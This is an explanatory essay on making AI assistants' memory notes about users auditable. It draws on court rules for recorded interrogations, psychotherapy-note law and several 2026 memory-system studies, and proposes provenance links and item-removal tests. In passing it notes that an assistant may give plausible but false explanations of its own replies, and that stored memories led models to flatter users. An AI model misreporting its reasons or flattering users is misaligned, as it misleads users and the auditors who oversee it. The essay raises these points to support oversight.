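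The Supreme Court of Alaska ruled that police must record the whole of such an interrogation where they can, and that courts should generally exclude the suspect's statement if police fail to do so without a good excuse. The court was concerned mainly that officers and defendants alike forget facts or "reconstruct and interpret past events differently", rather than that they lie. One officer had described it as normal practice to get a suspect's statement into the desired shape before recording it. An auditor faces much the same problem when a memory system keeps a tidy note and deletes the conversation it came from.

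A recording with a gap can be unreliable too. In *State of New Jersey v. D.G.* (1999), the Supreme Court of New Jersey considered a video of a child's interview that had a seven-minute gap. An aunt had become involved, and the child had talked to a detective off the record. The court held that the part after the gap wasn't reliable enough to use as evidence. Similarly, if Maya has deleted some of her chats about a quarrel, an auditor should be wary of what the remaining ones seem to show.

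Courts also need to know what questions were asked. Quimbee's *State v. Michaels* describes a New Jersey case in which investigators questioned children from a class of three- to five-year-olds about their teacher. They used leading questions, mild threats and rewards for certain answers, and interviewed some of the children repeatedly over nearly two years. An appeal court reversed the teacher's conviction because the questioning had been improper, which nobody could have judged from the answers alone.

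Chat logs now also serve as evidence. In the New York Times case, the order to produce the whole sample of ChatGPT logs let the news organisations look for copied text themselves instead of relying on OpenAI's selection. Summaries of the chats would have been little use, because a claim about copying depends on the exact wording of ChatGPT's replies. Logs are much more useful for settling that kind of dispute than for determining what Maya felt about a birthday.

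### Notes that therapists keep apart

Psychotherapy offers a good argument for writing interpretations down. HHS, the US health department, defines psychotherapy notes as those a mental health professional writes to document or analyse what people said in a counselling session, and keeps separate from the patient's main record. The definition excludes diagnoses, symptoms, medication and progress.

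HIPAA gives these notes extra protection because they are especially sensitive and only the therapist who wrote them usually needs them. With few exceptions, such as the duty to report abuse, a provider needs the patient's authorisation before showing them to anyone, including another doctor treating the same patient.

A therapist can therefore write "angry with her sister, or worried about her mother?" and return to the question next week, with little risk that another clinic will treat it as a finding. An assistant with a memory profile instead includes its guess about Maya's feelings in the model's context for every conversation, even those about recipes. It would be closer to the therapist's practice if it stored interpretations separately and retrieved them only when Maya discusses her family.

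An assistant's memory differs from a therapist's notes in two ways. A therapist who rereads her own note usually remembers something of the session, whereas a later model has only the note. Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations* also lists psychotherapy notes as an exception to patients' right of access, though state law may let patients see them. Maya needs to see the assistant's interpretations because she is the most likely to notice a wrong one.

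### Summaries as an index

Layered memory keeps the verbatim record and uses summaries to search or interpret it. The system first stores the text of a conversation unchanged and gives each part a permanent label. A model then writes a short summary of each part, and ordinary software attaches that part's label to the summary as a provenance link. When Maya asks for something in May, the system can search the summaries and follow a link to the original text.

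In *Structured Distillation for Personalized Agent Memory*, Lewis (2026) tested summaries used only to find the original text. The study used 14,340 exchanges between one software developer and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. Claude Haiku 4.5 reduced each exchange to a sentence or two about what had been done, plus one distinguishing technical detail. It was told to reuse the participants' terms and not to paraphrase freely. In Maya's case, such a summary would keep "so done" instead of changing it to "frustrated".

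This cut the average exchange from 371 tokens to 38, roughly a tenfold reduction. Lewis's 11-fold figure is for the whole collection, which also lost its shortest exchanges.

Lewis ran 201 searches for past work to test whether the summaries still led to the right conversations, and measured the mean reciprocal rank. This is the average score across all the searches, where a search scores 1 if the first fully relevant result is at the top of the list, 1/2 if it is second, 1/3 if it is third, and so on.

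| Text searched | Best mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|
| Original exchanges | 0.745 |
| Summaries | 0.717 |
| Both together | 0.759 |

Searches of the originals and the summaries scored about the same overall, but they often succeeded on different queries. The best search of the originals ranked a fully relevant result first for 122 queries, and the best search of the summaries did so for 119, but only 77 queries were in both groups. Embedding search worked about as well on summaries as on originals. Keyword search did worse on summaries in all 20 comparisons, because they lacked most of the originals' unusual words.

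These results come from one person's work, and the five small models that judged relevance agreed only slightly more than chance. Coding chats also contain file names and error messages that make good search terms, while Maya's family chats have fewer such terms. A bad summary does limited harm here because, as with an emotion label that only guides the search, the assistant never receives "deep resentment" as a fact about Maya.

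### Opening the transcript only when necessary

Reading the original every time is slow. *From Lossy to Verified* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes TierMem, a system that answers from summaries when it can. It stores the transcript in unchangeable pages of about 1,000 tokens and links each summary to the pages it came from. For each question, a small model called a router checks whether the retrieved summaries are enough to answer it. If they aren't, the system reads the linked pages, then searches more widely if it still lacks the answer.

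| | Summaries only | Transcript when the router asks for it | Transcript always |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on LoCoMo | 75.5% | 85.1% | 87.3% |
| Correct on LongMemEval | 67.8% | 75.2% | 80.8% |
| Input tokens per LoCoMo question | 260 | 3,980 | 7,398 |
| Seconds per LoCoMo question | 1.2 | 6.8 | 17.2 |

On LoCoMo, the router recovered most of the accuracy the summaries had lost and used 46% fewer input tokens than reading the transcript every time. Zhu and colleagues report a saving of 54.1%, but that figure excludes the tokens the router itself used. On LongMemEval, the router recovered only a little over half of the lost accuracy.

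In a separate test of the provenance links, the system answered 81.7% of those questions correctly with the links and 77.5% when it had to go back to the transcript without them. The links therefore improve the assistant's accuracy, which gives a company a reason to build them even if it has no interest in audits.

The router still failed to open the transcript for 28% of the LoCoMo questions that needed it. The summaries were factual, and a typical fault was replacing a specific answer, such as "Sweden", with a vaguer one, such as "her home country". A router can learn to detect that kind of gap. But "Harbours deep resentment toward her sister" looks like a complete answer to any question about how Maya feels, and a router that doesn't see her message has little evidence that the note is wrong. For notes about feelings, it would be safer to open the transcript whenever the note is about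 to affect a reply.

There is a little evidence on how people use a summary alongside its source. The web article *Your saved summary is an index, not evidence* describes a 2025 study in which eight physicians reviewed heart-failure cases with both an AI summary and the full chart. They did no better or worse than with the chart alone, and they went back to the chart when the summary seemed to lack detail. The study was very small, and none of the physicians had to rely on the summary alone.

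### Keeping quotations or old versions

Keeping selected quotations and discarding the rest of the transcript takes less storage. *EMBER* (Li, Banerjee and Che, 2026) trained a model to choose which excerpts to keep, up to 8,192 tokens, before any questions were asked. Answers based on these excerpts scored 0.30 for how well they matched the correct answers, compared with 0.12 for summaries of similar size and 0.18 for the best rival method.

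Quotations were clearly better than summaries when space was limited. But selection kept only about 32% of the necessary evidence, and perfect selection would have raised the score to 0.45. A note that quotes "so done with my sister" lets someone check those words, but if the system has discarded the "lol", the quotation is accurate but misleading.

In VerMem, which Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Verifiable Memory*, every long-term memory entry records its content, source, status and earlier versions. An update adds a new version and keeps the old one. A deletion hides the entry from ordinary searches but doesn't erase it. With this kind of history, an auditor could find the rewrite that dropped "half joking" from Maya's note. Maya would need a separate way to erase the entry, since hiding it wouldn't satisfy a request for erasure.

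VerMem averaged 48.0 across five sets of tasks, compared with 42.0 for the best rival. But those tasks involved things like simulated housework and science experiments, and the researchers wiped the memory after each one, so VerMem never had to remember a person from one conversation to the next. The main comparisons also don't test the source field separately. VerMem averaged only 41.8 when trained without feedback on the quality of its memory decisions, so most of its lead seems to come from that feedback.

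### An emotional note that someone could check

For Maya's message, an auditable note might say "seemed annoyed with her sister" and carry the fields below.

| Field | Maya's note | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Quoted words | The whole message, including "lol" | EMBER's excerpts beat summaries on factual questions |
| Link | Her message, the assistant's draft and her reaction | TierMem's links improved answers that needed the transcript |
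| Date | 12 March | Dated notes helped with some questions about time in earlier comparisons |
| Reported or inferred | Inferred | Not tested separately in the systems above |
| Confidence | Low, may be joking | Models were poor at predicting where human readers would disagree about an event |
| Expiry | 12 April, unless confirmed | Not tested in the systems above |
| User confirmation | Not yet asked | Not tested in the systems above |

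The evidence for including quotations, links and dates comes from notes about facts and events. It doesn't show that these details make notes about feelings more accurate, but an auditor would need them even if they didn't improve accuracy.

A confidence field is useful only if someone has checked it against users' own reports. If a system marks 1,000 notes as 80% likely to be right, users should confirm about 800 of them when asked. If they confirm only 500, the field makes the notes look more reliable than they are. Until a company has tested this, plain wording such as "may be joking" is probably safer, and it also gives the model that later reads the note a reason for the doubt.

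The expiry date should apply only to the interpretation. After 12 April, "seemed annoyed" would drop out of Maya's memory profile, but she could still search for what she wrote. The right period is a guess, though a month seems more than long enough for annoyance about a birthday and much too short for grief.

Asking Maya to confirm the note is the most direct check, but the question can influence her answer. "How were things with your sister that evening?" is better than "Do you resent your sister?", which is close to the suggestive questions that worried the courts. The system should store the question with her answer and its date. Asking about every note would be tiresome, so an assistant could wait until an unconfirmed note is about to affect something important, such as an invitation.

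### Which item changed the reply?

A provenance link shows where a note came from, but it can't show that the interpretation is right. "Harbours deep resentment" could link correctly to Maya's message and still be wrong. The link might even make the note more convincing to someone who doesn't follow it. *Your saved summary is an index, not evidence* similarly warns that asking an assistant to cite its sources makes a weak answer look better sourced if nobody opens the file.

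The links can also be too broad or too narrow. Software can record everything the model received when it wrote the note, but the auditor may then have to read pages of text to find the relevant sentence. Having the model pick out the sentence saves the auditor time, but the model may pick the wrong one or leave out the remark that shows Maya was joking. A system could store both the full record and the model's selection.

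The hardest part of the audit is finding the item that shaped the reply. A log can show that the model received Maya's note, her message and thirty other items before it wrote "I know things have been tense between us", but not which of them led to that line. Perhaps none did, since a model could write it just because awkward family dinners are common in its training data. Asking the assistant is unreliable, because it may give a plausible explanation that isn't the real one.

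A better test is to remove one item, have the model write the invitation again, and compare the results. Because a model can give different answers to the same request, the auditor has to repeat this many times. The effect of an item is then

P(bad line with all items) − P(bad line without this item)

Suppose that 14 out of 20 drafts mention tension when the model receives everything, but only 3 out of 20 do when the note about resentment is missing. The effect is 0.70 − 0.15 = 0.55, so the note was probably responsible. PersistBench used the same logic on a larger scale, removing notes and finding that models flattered users less.

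The test can miss the cause if two items have the same effect. If Maya's profile also contains "has a strained relationship with her sister", removing either note may change almost nothing, because the other is enough to produce the line. The auditor would have to remove both. Provenance links can help by showing which notes came from the same message.

The auditor also needs the same model and the exact input it received in May, including the wording of each note. If the company has retired the model or rewritten the notes without keeping the old versions, the auditor can no longer run this test on Maya's invitation.
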